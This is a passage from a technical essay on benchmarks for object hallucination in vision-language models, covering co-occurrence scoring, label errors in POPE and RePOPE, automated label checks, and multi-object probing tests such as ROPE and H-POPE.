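The researchers go down the list to the first object that their checks find to be absent, which is the baseball cap. For the question about a present object, they then choose the object in the picture with the highest PMI with the cap, which is the baseball bat.

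Most of this list fits the scene far better than a car or a dining table would, but it also shows a problem with open vocabularies. HalluScope's candidates include names from an object detector as well as COCO's classes, so one thing can have several names. "Baseball player" comes first even though "person" is already listed as present in the picture, so a careless check could label a visible player as absent. An open vocabulary probably also has many more rare names than COCO's 80 classes, and therefore more unstable scores.

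The power outlet may result from this instability or from its association with the chair. Because the formula replaces negative values with zero, an object that tends to appear with chairs keeps its full score from that pairing, even if it almost never appears near a baseball bat. If the formula kept negative values, the bat would lower the object's score.

Adding PMI values has some justification in probability theory. Suppose the objects present, $a_1,\dots,a_k$, occur independently of one another, both overall and among the images that contain $o$. Bayes' rule then gives

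$$\log_2 P(o\mid a_1,\dots,a_k)=\log_2 P(o)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{PMI}(a_i,o)$$

The left side is how likely $o$ is, given the rest of the scene. The first term on the right is the overall frequency of $o$, and the sum is what the scene adds. A researcher should include both terms to find the absent objects that are most likely overall, and conditional probability does roughly that. To test whether the scene causes errors, they should use only the sum.

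The independence assumption is false. A fork, a knife and a spoon usually appear together because someone is eating, but the sum counts each one as separate evidence for a dining table. This exaggerates the scores of objects that belong to a large group that often appears together.

### Whose statistics to count

Any of these formulas can use counts from different sources. The usual source is the benchmark's own annotations, which are easy to obtain and refer to things visible in the image but, as with POPE, may not match the model's training data.

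Another option is to count how often words appear together in captions from the training data. Qu and Xie calculated PMI for pairs among 21,718 words, using the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images with text from the web. They then trained a version of LLaVA whose vision encoder had learned from the same collection. On yes/no questions whose correct answer was "yes", the model said "yes" more often when the words in the question had a higher average PMI, with a correlation of 0.77. This comparison leaves out questions whose correct answer was "no", so it doesn't show that the model also says "yes" more often when the object is missing, though Qu and Xie conclude that frequent pairings make it say "yes" whatever the image contains.

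In the same study, Qu and Xie used LAION's counts to test a LLaVA built on OpenAI's CLIP encoder, whose training data has not been released, and found almost the same relation between accuracy and PMI. Different web collections may have similar enough statistics for one to stand in for another when a model's training data is secret. However, these counts are for the vision encoder's training data. Estimating the language prior in particular would require counts from the text that trained the language model, and even those wouldn't show which part of the combined model produced an error.

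Captions are also an imperfect record of what is in a picture. People rarely mention the table under a birthday cake, so tables and cakes could have a low co-occurrence score in captions but a high one in photographs. Qu and Xie acknowledge that they haven't checked this against human labels. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found many mismatches between captions and images, so it counts concepts in each separately and then combines the two.

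It is also possible to count what the model itself writes. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, do this for a training method called APASI:

1. The model describes a large set of images.
2. A program extracts the objects from each description and merges synonyms.
3. The program builds a graph in which each object is a node, and the weight of the link between two objects is how often they appear in the same description.
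4. To create a false sentence for a given description, the researchers look up an object that often accompanies the ones mentioned but isn't mentioned itself. The model then writes about it without seeing the image.

The graph is appealing for a test because it reflects the associations of the model being tested and requires no access to its training data. However, an object that the description leaves out may still be in the picture, so the test would need a separate check that the object is absent. The link weights are frequencies, which give common objects the same advantage as in POPE, so PMI would be a better choice.

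Using the graph to choose questions can also be circular. If a model often invents chairs beside tables, this strengthens the link between "chair" and "table" in the graph. The graph will then lead to questions about chairs, and the model will do badly on them. Building the graph from one set of images and testing on another would at least test whether the graph predicts errors on new images. Each model would also get its own questions, which makes it hard to compare models.

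(The co-occurrence score in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* also uses descriptions instead of images. It is a sum over the hallucinated objects in a caption, so it tends to increase with the number of hallucinations, even if each object's associations are no stronger than usual.)

### Separating frequency from co-occurrence

PMI doesn't guarantee that expected and unexpected absent objects are equally common. It tends to select rare classes unless a high minimum count is set, in which case it tends to leave them out. A model may answer "yes" more readily about common objects in any scene, and the split gap would include this effect.

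A researcher can control for frequency directly by dividing each photograph's absent classes into groups of about equal frequency, then choosing the classes with the highest and lowest PMI scores from the same group. For a kitchen photograph, these might be a refrigerator and a zebra, if the two are about equally common in the collection. Overall frequency in that collection then can't explain a difference in false-positive rates between the matched objects. "Person" is best left out, because no other COCO class is nearly as common.

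A two-by-two design goes further and measures both effects. It asks about four kinds of absent object in each photograph. The false-positive rates below are invented, for photographs of kitchens:

| | Expected in a kitchen | Unexpected in a kitchen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common overall | Bowl: 30% | Car: 12% | 18 points |
| Rare overall | Toaster: 20% | Parking meter: 4% | 16 points |
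| Difference | 10 points | 8 points | |

Someone who compared only bowls with parking meters would find a gap of 26 points and might attribute all of it to the scene. In the full table, the average effect is 17 points for expectation and 9 for frequency. If the effect of expectation had been much larger for common objects than for rare ones, the table would have shown that too.

Real data would need many classes in each cell, since a single odd class could otherwise produce the result. It would also help to test each class both in scenes where it is expected and in scenes where it is not, for example by asking about toasters and parking meters in both kitchens and streets. If a model reports absent toasters more often in kitchens and absent parking meters more often in streets, then neither the frequency of the two objects nor a general tendency to answer "yes" to one of them can explain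 the pattern. Visual differences between the scenes could still contribute, because kitchens contain more small metal boxes that look like toasters.

Common objects can't have very high PMI, so the "expected" objects in the top row will usually have weaker associations than those in the bottom row. Choosing rare objects with only moderate PMI makes the rows more comparable, but COCO has only 80 classes to choose from. For an existing set of questions, an alternative is to fit a statistical model that predicts wrong "yes" answers from the object's log frequency and PMI. This will work badly if almost all the expected objects are common, as they are in POPE.

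No published benchmark appears to match absent objects on frequency or to cross frequency with co-occurrence. Li and colleagues examined the two factors in separate charts, and POPE's popular and adversarial splits overlap too much to separate their effects. DASH varies only frequency, using four sets of 25 objects that range from the most common in the OpenImages dataset to some that never appear in it. CONCOR varies co-occurrence but does not control frequency, so its most expected object is often likely to be a person. HalluScope comes closest, because PMI removes most of the advantage of common objects. Frequency is therefore less likely to explain HalluScope's large gaps than POPE's, but it remains a possible explanation because HalluScope draws its random objects uniformly, without matching them on frequency.

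## Checking that the absent objects are absent

All of these ways of choosing questions assume that an object missing from a photograph's labels is absent from the photograph. But annotators overlook things, and a model that correctly reports an overlooked object then appears to hallucinate. These errors can affect the gap between splits because they are unlikely to be equally common in each one. Objects that usually belong in a scene are also the most likely to be there without a label.

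### Why expected objects have more label errors

Suppose a share $p$ of kitchen photographs contain some object, and annotators overlook it in a share $m$ of those. If they never label an object that isn't there, then the share of photographs without the label that nevertheless contain the object is

$$\frac{pm}{pm+(1-p)}$$

In an invented example, half of all kitchen photographs contain a cup, one in a hundred contains an umbrella, and annotators overlook each of them 5% of the time. About 4.8% of the photographs with no "cup" label contain a cup, but only 0.05% of those with no "umbrella" label contain an umbrella. A question about a supposedly absent cup is therefore nearly a hundred times as likely to be marked with the wrong answer as one about a supposedly absent umbrella. In practice, annotators probably miss cups more often than umbrellas, because everyday objects are often small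 or half hidden.

COCO's labels are quite incomplete. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated 5,000 of its validation images and found 51,487 objects, compared with 36,781 in the original labels. Some of the increase comes from individually labelling objects that COCO had marked as a group. Experts then searched 600 of the images for anything still missing, and estimated that the original labels lacked 13.1% of the visible objects and the new ones 6.1%. Comparing the original and new labels turned up 16,219 missing objects, but most were small or hard to identify, and only 2,685 were at least 40 pixels high and had a class the annotators largely agreed on.

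These figures overstate the problem for yes/no questions because they count individual objects. If annotators labelled nine chairs and missed a tenth, "chair" is still on the list for that image.

### What RePOPE found

The error rate is known for POPE itself. Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck all 500 photographs and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question. The counts below follow from their published totals, and each row adds up to 1,500.

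| Questions in POPE | Object present | Ambiguous | Object absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random negatives | 5 (0.3%) | 19 (1.3%) | 1,476 (98.4%) |
| Popular negatives | 39 (2.6%) | 66 (4.4%) | 1,395 (93.0%) |
| Adversarial negatives | 33 (2.2%) | 109 (7.3%) | 1,358 (90.5%) |
| Positives, the same in every split | 1,154 (76.9%) | 207 (13.8%) | 139 (9.3%) |

The overlooked objects include people in the background or behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player, and a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. These errors are slightly more common in the popular split than in the adversarial one. This may be because, under the popular rule, every photograph without a "person" label gets a question about a person, and people in the background are easy to miss.

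Ambiguous questions are most common in the adversarial split, and many of them depend on what a word means. COCO's annotators were inconsistent about whether an airport vehicle is a car, whether a teddy bear is a bear and whether a motorcycle is a kind of bicycle. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024), which introduced an earlier corrected version called POPE-R, gives the example of a table with a bag on it and no food, which is hard to classify as a dining table or not. Questions about dining tables are common enough in the adversarial split for this one vague name to matter.

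Both corrected versions leave out the ambiguous questions. This is reasonable when the dispute is about a word, since a model that calls an airport vehicle a car hasn't invented an object. It is less clearly right when the picture is unclear. A model's expectations should influence its answers most when the visual evidence is weak, so removing every blurred or half-hidden case could remove some of the effect the test is meant to detect. Recording the two kinds of ambiguity separately would be better.

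The positives have far more errors than the negatives, mostly because annotators mistook an object for a similar-looking or related one. POPE counts a scooter as a motorcycle, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, parsley as broccoli, and a kite on someone's shoulder as an umbrella. These errors don't affect the split gap on POPE's original labels, but they affect overall scores. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system in which a small model answers some questions immediately and passes the rest to a larger one. On POPE, 234 of the small model's immediate answers were wrong according to the original labels. The corrected labels made 137 of them right and removed another 41 as ambiguous.

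Errors in the positives also reward models that readily say "yes". InternVL2.5-26B said "yes" to roughly 255 of the 346 positives that were wrong or ambiguous, and POPE gave it credit for all of them. The larger InternVL2.5-78B said "yes" to only about 160. When Neuhaus and Hein re-scored 17 models, the ranking by average F1 changed a great deal:

| Model | Rank on POPE's labels | Rank on the corrected labels |
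|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 | 10 |
| Ovis2-8B | 2 | 3 |
| Ovis2-4B | 3 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 4 | 12 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 | 4 |

The original scores were all between 85.7% and 90.1%, so fairly small changes reordered the models. The rankings by precision and by recall stayed roughly the same.

### The corrected random split is no longer random

The corrected benchmark, RePOPE, reverses every label that the two checkers disagreed with. The 139 positives whose object turned out to be absent therefore become negatives in all three splits. RePOPE's random split has 1,615 negatives, but POPE drew only 1,476 of them at random. The other 139 are about objects that a person once thought they saw in the picture.

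Models find the questions that RePOPE relabelled from "yes" to "no" much harder than questions about randomly drawn objects. Ovis2-4B, one of the most accurate models in the study, had 24 false positives on POPE's random split and 49 on RePOPE's. Relabelling can't create new false positives among the randomly drawn objects, so at least 25 of the 49 must come from the 139 questions relabelled "no". Ovis2-4B therefore wrongly answered "yes" to between 18% and 35% of those questions, compared with at most 1.6% of the questions about randomly drawn objects.

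False positives on the random split nearly doubled for most models. Neuhaus and Hein infer that label errors had been hiding half of the models' mistakes there, and they question how reliably the split can measure this kind of error. POPE had indeed been counting those answers as correct. But the hidden mistakes are not about randomly chosen objects, so they are weak evidence of how often a model accepts an object unrelated to the scene.

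Ovis2-4B had a false-positive rate of between 5.4% and 7.2% on adversarial negatives that the checkers confirmed as absent, well below its rate on the 139 new negatives. This suggests that something resembling the absent object can mislead a model more than a scene that merely suits it. The comparison isn't clean, because the new negatives had already fooled a person, and many of the objects also suit their scenes (parsley and broccoli both belong on a plate).

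RePOPE's splits give a misleading baseline if used unchanged. Ovis2-4B's false-positive rates are 3.0% on the random split and 8.2% on the adversarial one, so it seems to accept expected objects 2.7 times as often as random ones. On the original negatives that the checkers confirmed, it accepts them at least 4.4 times as often. Scoring only those confirmed negatives and leaving out the other 139 negatives solves the problem, and is easy for anyone who has kept the model's answer to each question.

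### How much of the gap comes from label errors

The number of doubtful questions puts a rough limit on how much label errors can add to the split gap. In the adversarial split, 142 negatives (9.5%) were wrong or ambiguous, so they can add at most 9.5 percentage points. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, which had the most false positives of the 17 models, has a gap of 26.6 points on POPE's labels, so at least 17.1 points can't be due to label errors. Ovis2-4B has a gap of 8.1 points, and label errors could explain all of it.

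The published totals allow a much closer estimate. Ovis2-4B had 123 false positives on RePOPE's adversarial split and 49 on the random one. Both splits contain the same 139 new negatives, so the difference of 74 comes entirely from the original negatives that the checkers confirmed. On POPE's own labels, the difference was $146-24=122$. The other 48 extra false positives must therefore come from questions with a wrong or ambiguous label.

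Correct "yes" answers show how those 48 divide. Ovis2-4B has 1,113 in RePOPE's random split and 1,127 in the adversarial one. The positives left over from POPE are the same in both, so the 14 additional ones must come from objects that POPE wrongly listed as absent. The remaining 34 come from ambiguous questions. The same steps work for the weaker model:

| | Ovis2-4B | InternVL2.5-26B-MPO |
|---|---|---|
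| False positives on POPE's adversarial split, minus those on its random split | 122 | 399 |
| Part of the difference where the object was present | 14 | 27 |
| Part where the question was ambiguous | 34 | 85 |
| Part where the object was absent | 74 | 287 |
| Split gap on POPE's labels | 8.1 points | 26.6 points |
| Split gap on confirmed negatives only | 5.4 to 5.6 points | 21.6 to 21.8 points |

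The last row is a range because the two false-positive rates depend on $F$, which can lie between 25 and 49 for Ovis2-4B and between 70 and 94 for the other model.

Label problems therefore account for about a third of the gap for Ovis2-4B and a little under a fifth for InternVL2.5-26B-MPO. Across all 17 models, questions with a wrong or ambiguous label account for between 28% and 48% of the extra adversarial false positives, and the share tends to be higher for models that make few errors. A model that makes few real mistakes still detects objects that the labels miss, and these detections, counted as false positives, make up more of its total. As models improve, label errors are likely to account for more of the remaining gap.

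Reversing only the clearly wrong labels would reduce Ovis2-4B's gap by just one point or so, so most of the correction depends on dropping the ambiguous questions. Every model still has a gap after the full correction. Even PaliGemma2-3B, which had the fewest adversarial false positives, keeps about 2.1 of its original 3.6 points.

### Checking by hand

To correct the false-positive counts, a researcher building a new test only needs to check the negatives to which at least one of the tested models answered "yes", because a mislabelled negative that every model rejects adds no false positives. For Ovis2-4B, that means checking 170 questions from the random and adversarial splits instead of 3,000. The checkers shouldn't know which split a question belongs to, and should also see some questions that every model answered "no" to, mixed in with the rest. Otherwise they may learn that the object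 is usually missing and stop looking carefully. *DASH* uses a more thorough procedure for its benchmark, DASH-B, and has two people confirm that each selected image lacks the object.

Checkers' expectations can also affect what they see. Penquitt and colleagues asked annotators to name the object inside a box, with or without a suggested class. The suggestion raised the probability of that class by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects and 4.5 for animals. The question "Is there a cup in this image?" also suggests an answer, so checkers may see a cup in a vague shape beside a sink more readily than they would see an umbrella there. Some real hallucinations would then count as correct answers, mostly in the split of expected objects, and the measured gap between the splits would be too small. A second checker helps only if the two don't make the same mistake. To make that less likely,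 the first person could draw a box around the supposed cup and a second person could name what is in the box without a suggested class.

### Checking by machine

For HalluScope, Khayatan and colleagues automated the check. One set of questions takes its candidate objects from COCO's labels, and the other takes them from the detector Florence-2. For each candidate:

1. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes, receives the object's name. If it finds no matching region, the pipeline labels the object absent.
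2. If it finds a region with a confidence score above 0.6, the pipeline labels the object present.
3. If the score is lower, a vision-language model decides. It receives the cropped region and its own description of the whole image, and answers whether the object is present.

In one example, Grounding DINO detects an umbrella with a score of 0.61, and the pipeline accepts it immediately. In another, it detects a "handbag" with a score of 0.598, and the vision-language model correctly rejects it because the object is a shopping bag. A third image contains a flag that scores only 0.41, and the vision-language model confirms that the flag is there. A single threshold wouldn't work because any threshold low enough to accept the flag would also accept the "handbag".

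Khayatan and colleagues note that the detector's confidence depends on an object's size, prominence and how much of it is hidden. If a small or hidden object gets no region at all, the process stops at the first step and labels the object "absent". As with human annotators, these misses should affect expected objects more. Results on finding errors in COCO's labels are a reason for caution. The most accurate automatic method that Penquitt and colleagues tested, which ranks Grounding DINO's unmatched detections by confidence, found 51% of the errors, and only 38% of the errors it proposed were real. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) also reports that false predictions by its reference detector affected the results. Both studies had to find particular objects, not just decide whether a class appears in the image, so these numbers may considerably understate the accuracy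 of HalluScope's labels.

The vision-language model in the third step is Qwen2-VL-7B, which is also one of the five models that HalluScope tests. Another, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, belongs to the same family. These two have the lowest false-positive rates on the expected absent objects:

| Model | False positives, COCO candidates | False positives, Florence-2 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.2% | 16.2% |
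| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.5% | 20.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1% | 26.7% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 38.8% | 40.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.4% | 37.6% |

When the third step decides that an object is absent, Qwen2-VL's own answer is counted as correct. If Qwen2-VL misses a cap that is in the image, the pipeline labels the cap absent, so Qwen2-VL is marked correct for missing it again and a model that detects the cap appears to hallucinate. If Qwen2-VL reports a cap that isn't there, the pipeline labels it present and moves on to the next candidate, so the test leaves out a question that Qwen2-VL would probably have got wrong. Both kinds of error favour Qwen2-VL, and they probably also favour Qwen2.5-VL to some extent, if related models tend to make similar mistakes.

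Self-agreement can only help on questions that reached the third step. Qwen2-VL leads InternVL3.5 by 21.9 points on the COCO candidates. Self-agreement could explain this whole lead only if Qwen2-VL had labelled at least 22% of the expected absent objects, and that assumes Qwen2-VL answered all of those questions correctly and InternVL3.5 none. With more realistic error rates, the share would have to be much larger. The two Qwen models also do better than the others on random absent objects, which should rarely produce a borderline detection, so some of their lead is probably real. However, Qwen2-VL has no such lead on POPE, where the labels come from people. Khayatan and colleagues report 86.9% accuracy for Qwen2-VL and 87.6% for LLaVA-1.5. This isn't a fair comparison either, since LLaVA's developers fine-tuned it largely on COCO images and POPE wrongly labels some absent objects as present,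 which favours models that readily say "yes".

The simplest test would be to score the questions that ended at the first step separately from those that Qwen2-VL decided. If Qwen2-VL's lead is about the same on both, self-agreement isn't the main reason for the lead. Khayatan and colleagues suggest using several vision-language models for the check, so that it depends less on any one of them. Choosing checkers from model families that the benchmark doesn't test would be safer still, as would having people check a random sample of negatives from each split, since several models can share the same prior about what belongs at a baseball game.

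## Asking about several objects at once

POPE uses a separate prompt for each object, so no answer can affect the next. Asking about several objects in one prompt takes less compute and is closer to what a model does when it describes a picture. But the model's earlier answers become input for its later ones, so its third answer depends on the picture, the question and its first two answers.

When a model is asked about several objects at once, it may make errors for two reasons besides expecting an object because of the scene. It may copy an earlier answer or continue a pattern in its answers. It may also recognise each object less well because it has to process several together, which is called divided attention below.

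In their published order, POPE's six questions about a photograph have the correct answers "yes, no, yes, no, yes, no". If a researcher put all six into one prompt in that order, a model could get most of them right just by continuing the alternation. Shuffling the questions would prevent this.

### How ROPE works

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, built a benchmark called ROPE (Recognition-based Object Probing Evaluation) to study these effects. It uses photographs from COCO and from ADE20K, another collection of labelled scenes. The steps are:

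1. Keep objects from the 50 most common classes, leaving out any whose box covers less than 1% of the image.
2. Discard photographs with fewer than five such objects, and allow very little overlap between boxes.
3. Draw numbered red boxes around five of the objects.
4. Give the model the list of 50 classes and ask it to name the class of the object in each box.

A random guess is right 2% of the time. The researchers put the questions in four ways:

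- *All at once*: the model names all five objects in one reply.
- *All at once, with a fixed format* ("student forcing"): the researchers supply the template and the model fills in only the names, so a badly formatted reply can't count as a recognition error.
- *With correct earlier answers* ("teacher forcing"): this also uses the template, but the researchers replace each earlier answer with the correct one before the model names the next object.
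- *One at a time*: the model gets five separate prompts.

The splits differ in the classes of the five boxed objects. In the "wild" split, the boxes are chosen at random from the photograph. In the homogeneous split, all five objects belong to one class (AAAAA), and in the heterogeneous split, each belongs to a different class (ABCDE).

In the adversarial split, the first four objects belong to one class and the fifth to another (AAAAB), such as four apples and then an orange. The objects aren't chosen by co-occurrence statistics, and the orange is in the image. The split shares only its name with POPE's adversarial split, so a model's scores on the two aren't comparable.

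*Heterogeneous* is also easy to misread. ROPE only requires the objects in this split to be different, and its example is a fork, a knife, a whisk, a lemon and a jar. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), which uses ROPE to evaluate a method for reducing hallucination, describes the objects as unrelated.

### Accuracy by mode and split

These are percentages of correct names from 2024 models, on photographs outside the training portions of the two collections. LLaVA here is version 1.6.

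| Model | Mode | Wild | Homogeneous | Heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | All at once | 30.6 | 68.1 | 10.3 |
| LLaVA-7B | Correct earlier answers | 31.9 | 90.3 | 13.3 |
| LLaVA-7B | One at a time | 34.9 | 64.4 | 16.2 |
| LLaVA-34B | All at once | 29.3 | 79.4 | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-34B | Correct earlier answers | 37.4 | 95.5 | 17.9 |
| LLaVA-34B | One at a time | 51.7 | 77.9 | 30.8 |
| MiniCPM-V | All at once | 33.0 | 59.9 | 16.6 |
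| MiniCPM-V | Correct earlier answers | 31.9 | 61.0 | 16.3 |
| MiniCPM-V | One at a time | 25.6 | 47.8 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o | All at once | 63.3 | 80.3 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4o | One at a time | 63.5 | 79.8 | 53.7 |

(OpenAI's interface didn't allow the researchers to supply GPT-4o's earlier answers.)

Chen, Ma and colleagues conclude that asking about a more varied set of objects causes more hallucination. But most of the difference between the homogeneous and heterogeneous splits remains when the model is asked about one object at a time and so has no earlier answers to copy. For LLaVA-7B, the difference is 58 points when it is asked about all the objects at once and 48 points when it is asked about them one at a time. For GPT-4o, it is 26 points either way. The splits contain different photographs, and the objects in the heterogeneous split are probably harder to name. The homogeneous photographs,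 which have five boxes of one class, are likely to show very common things such as people and cars, which a model could often guess. Comparing joint and separate questions about the same objects therefore shows the effect of asking jointly more clearly.

### Copying earlier answers

LLaVA's accuracy of over 90% on the homogeneous split, when it had correct earlier answers, has at least three possible explanations. Those answers could have helped the model recognise objects in general or only the repeated class, or the model could have repeated the previous word. The adversarial split was designed to distinguish these explanations. If the earlier answers improved recognition in general, the model should name the orange more accurately after four correct "apple" answers than when asked about it alone. If they helped only with apples, accuracy on the orange should stay the same, and if the model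 was repeating words, it should fall.

It fell to zero. Chen, Ma and colleagues also reversed the order (BAAAA), which gives four results for LLaVA-7B on the odd object in the same 334 photographs:

| How the model was asked about the odd object | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 78 | 23.4% |
| First of five | 64 | 19.2% |
| Last of five, after the model's own answers | 44 | 13.2% |
| Last of five, after four correct answers | 0 | 0.0% |

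Almost all of the wrong answers in the last row repeated the class of the other four objects.

The comparison also separates copying from expectation based on the picture. A model might call an orange an apple because the picture has four apples, which make a fifth quite likely. But those apples are in the photograph in every row of the table, so the fall from 78 correct answers to none must come from how the researchers asked.

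It is less clear that the model was merely repeating the earlier word. Four "apple" answers are also textual evidence that the picture shows apples, which could make the language model more likely to predict another. One could test this by supplying answers that suggest an object without naming it, such as "fork, knife, spoon", and checking whether the model then mistakes a plate for a bowl more often.

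Copying varied a lot between models. LLaVA-34B named 34.7% of the odd objects correctly when asked about them alone, but only 5.2% after four correct answers, while MiniCPM-V hardly changed (18.0% and 17.7%). GPT-4o scored 54.5% when asked about the odd objects alone and 53.6% when they came last of five, a difference of three photographs. It did much better on the other four objects (about 75% each when asked about together), but it also did better on them when asked about one at a time, so a drop in accuracy between the fourth and fifth boxes does not by itself show copying.

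Models can also copy from the list of options. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered one question with the first five classes on the list, in order. Chen, Ma and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to be classes from early in the list. If a researcher lists common objects first, this tendency will look like an effect of frequency, so the order should vary from question to question.

### Handling five boxes together

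The first of the five boxes gives the clearest test of divided attention, because the model has no earlier answers to copy. These are the results for the wild split:

| Model | First box, alone | First box, all at once | Fifth box, alone | Fifth box, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 35.0% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 30.1% |
| LLaVA-13B | 41.0% | 29.8% | 42.5% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-34B | 48.3% | 26.6% | 53.8% | 28.4% |
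| GPT-4V | 47.1% | 49.5% | 46.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 64.4% | 64.7% | 63.7% |

LLaVA-7B and the two GPT models named the first object about as well with five boxes as with one. LLaVA-13B lost 11 points. LLaVA-34B lost 22 but regained 12 when the researchers fixed the format, so over half of its apparent loss was a failure to follow instructions. GPT-4V had no trouble with the first box but lost 8 points on the fifth, which suggests that its earlier answers or the length of the reply caused the drop.

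These comparisons probably understate the effect. The one-at-a-time prompts refer to boxes by number, so the other boxes may still have been drawn on the image and could have distracted the model even when it was asked about one object.

### Wrong names and absent objects

ROPE has no comparable test of whether the scene leads a model to expect an object, because none of its splits varies how well an object fits its surroundings. Chen, Ma and colleagues examined many other factors in LLaVA-13B's answers and found that the classes it wrongly named were on average about twice as common in COCO as the correct ones. This is a frequency effect like the one POPE's popular split is meant to measure, and it doesn't show that the rest of the scene influenced the answers.

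Their leading example is meant to show such an influence. GPT-4V called a whisk next to a knife a "fork", and they suggest it did so because knives and forks usually go together. When they asked whether there was a whisk next to a knife, it correctly said yes. However, the first box in this photograph contains a fork, which GPT-4V called an "apple". It may have detected the fork and attached the name to the wrong box, or it may have confused two thin metal utensils. Neither explanation requires an association between knives and forks.

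The example also shows why ROPE's errors aren't directly comparable with POPE's. In ROPE, every box contains an object and the model has to choose a class for it, so an error substitutes one name for another. A model that calls the orange an apple in a photograph with four apples hasn't claimed that an absent object is present, and it would be right to answer "yes" to "Is there an apple in the image?" When a model copies the class of the first four objects in the adversarial split, it always makes this kind of error. ROPE counts these substitutions as hallucinations, but they aren't object hallucinations in POPE's sense. ROPE also has no negatives, so it has no false-positive rate and no split gap.

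Researchers with the individual answers could use ROPE to learn more about how expectation affects errors. They could first exclude wrong answers that name another object in the photograph, since that object isn't absent. For the remaining errors from the one-at-a-time mode, they could check whether the wrong class has a higher PMI with the other objects than the correct class does. Comparing only pairs of correct and wrong classes with about the same degree of visual similarity would help to rule out visual confusion.

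### Attributes of the wrong object

Pham and Schott (2024), in *H-POPE*, study a related error with yes/no questions. Their benchmark asks POPE's questions about objects, then asks about colour, material and shape. They choose absent attributes by POPE's three rules and by a new "image-based" rule, under which they take an attribute of one object in the photograph and ask whether it applies to another. If a grey road sign stands in front of a green tree, the question would be whether the sign is green.

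A model that answers "yes" may have made a *binding error*, detecting the green but assigning it to the wrong object. Neither of the usual explanations for hallucination fits this error very well, because green is visible in the photograph and the model may not have expected the sign to be green.

Pham and Schott report that all three of the models they tested did worst under the image-based rule. Their own results don't support this. Overall accuracy was lowest under that rule only for InstructBLIP. LLaVA did slightly worse under the co-occurrence rule (67.9% against 68.3%), and mPLUG-Owl did slightly worse with random choices (56.0% against 56.2%). The false-positive rates on the attribute questions, which follow from the published accuracy and recall, make the difference between the models clearer:

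| How the absent attribute was chosen | mPLUG-Owl | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 38.1% | 34.1% | 14.5% |
| By overall frequency | 21.3% | 18.6% | 11.9% |
| By co-occurrence | 35.0% | 33.4% | 20.4% |
| From another object in the photograph | 35.9% | 33.0% | 25.3% |

InstructBLIP accepted attributes from other objects 11 points more often than random ones, which is what binding errors would produce. The other two models accepted them slightly less often than random ones. The benchmark is therefore evidence of binding errors in only one of three models, and that result could have other explanations. Many road signs are green, so a model could answer "yes" from expectation. A small sign in front of a tree may also share an image patch with the leaves, in which case the encoder may not have separated the two colours. A better comparison would use two colours that are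 equally typical of road signs, only one of which appears elsewhere in the photograph.

H-POPE's questions come one after another in a chat, so earlier answers could have affected later ones here too. Pham and Schott repeated the test with each question on its own and got similar results. A conversation may encourage copying less than ROPE's rigid list does, although an average could hide errors that cancel out. The scoring also has problems. In one example, a model says that a fence isn't made of iron because it is made of metal, which counts as wrong under the labels.

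### Newer tests

*FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asks about up to six objects in one question, one of which may be absent. For a photograph of a cat in a door frame, it might ask whether the model can see a cat and a pillar. The model chooses from five answers, and the correct one is that there is a cat and a door frame but no pillar. Unlike a model that makes an error in ROPE, a model that answers "yes" here is claiming that an absent object is present.

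To get credit, a model must correctly answer both this question and its counterpart about the real objects, which random guessing would achieve 4% of the time. On COCO images, LLaVA-1.6-7B scored 25.3%, InternVL-3.5-8B 75.0% and Gemini-2.5-Flash 75.7%. Accuracy fell as the number of objects in a question grew, although much less than when the researchers added attributes or relations. FINER doesn't vary co-occurrence. A language model proposes plausible substitutes for the real objects, but FINER has no matching set of implausible ones, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the models' expectations.

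*Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIOH, which asks about several photographs at once instead of several objects. A typical question is whether any of the images contains a zebra. The researchers choose hard negatives in two ways. They use COCO's conditional probabilities to find photographs that contain an object's usual companions but not the object, and they search for photographs without the object that CLIP still rates as similar to its name. The first method selects photographs where the object would be expected, while the second selects partly for visual resemblance, so separate scores would be needed to show which causes the errors. Across all of MIOH's tasks, which include counting and locating objects, the 29 models averaged 36.1%, and the best, Gemini-2.5 Pro, scored 64.4%.

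Questions about "any of these images" also become harder for a purely arithmetical reason. If a model wrongly sees a zebra in 5% of photographs, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *k* photographs is

$$1-(1-0.05)^k$$

This is about 34% for eight images. A higher error rate with more images suggests that the model has trouble combining them only if the rate is higher than we would expect from its answers to single images.

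CONCOR also puts several objects in one question and uses co-occurrence to choose them, but the model picks one option instead of judging each object. None of these tests compares expected and random absent objects both alone and in a list. To do this, a researcher could place each absent object after the same four questions about the same photograph. With invented false-positive rates, the result might be:

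| Absent object | Asked alone | Asked after four other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 20% | 32% |
| Random | 5% | 9% |
| Split gap | 15 points | 23 points |

Here the longer prompt widens the gap by 8 points. The researcher would need to supply the same four answers each time and vary the mix of "yes" and "no" among them, because the model could copy a run of "yes" answers, and that alone could raise both rates.

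## Scoring the splits: false positives, yes bias and sensitivity

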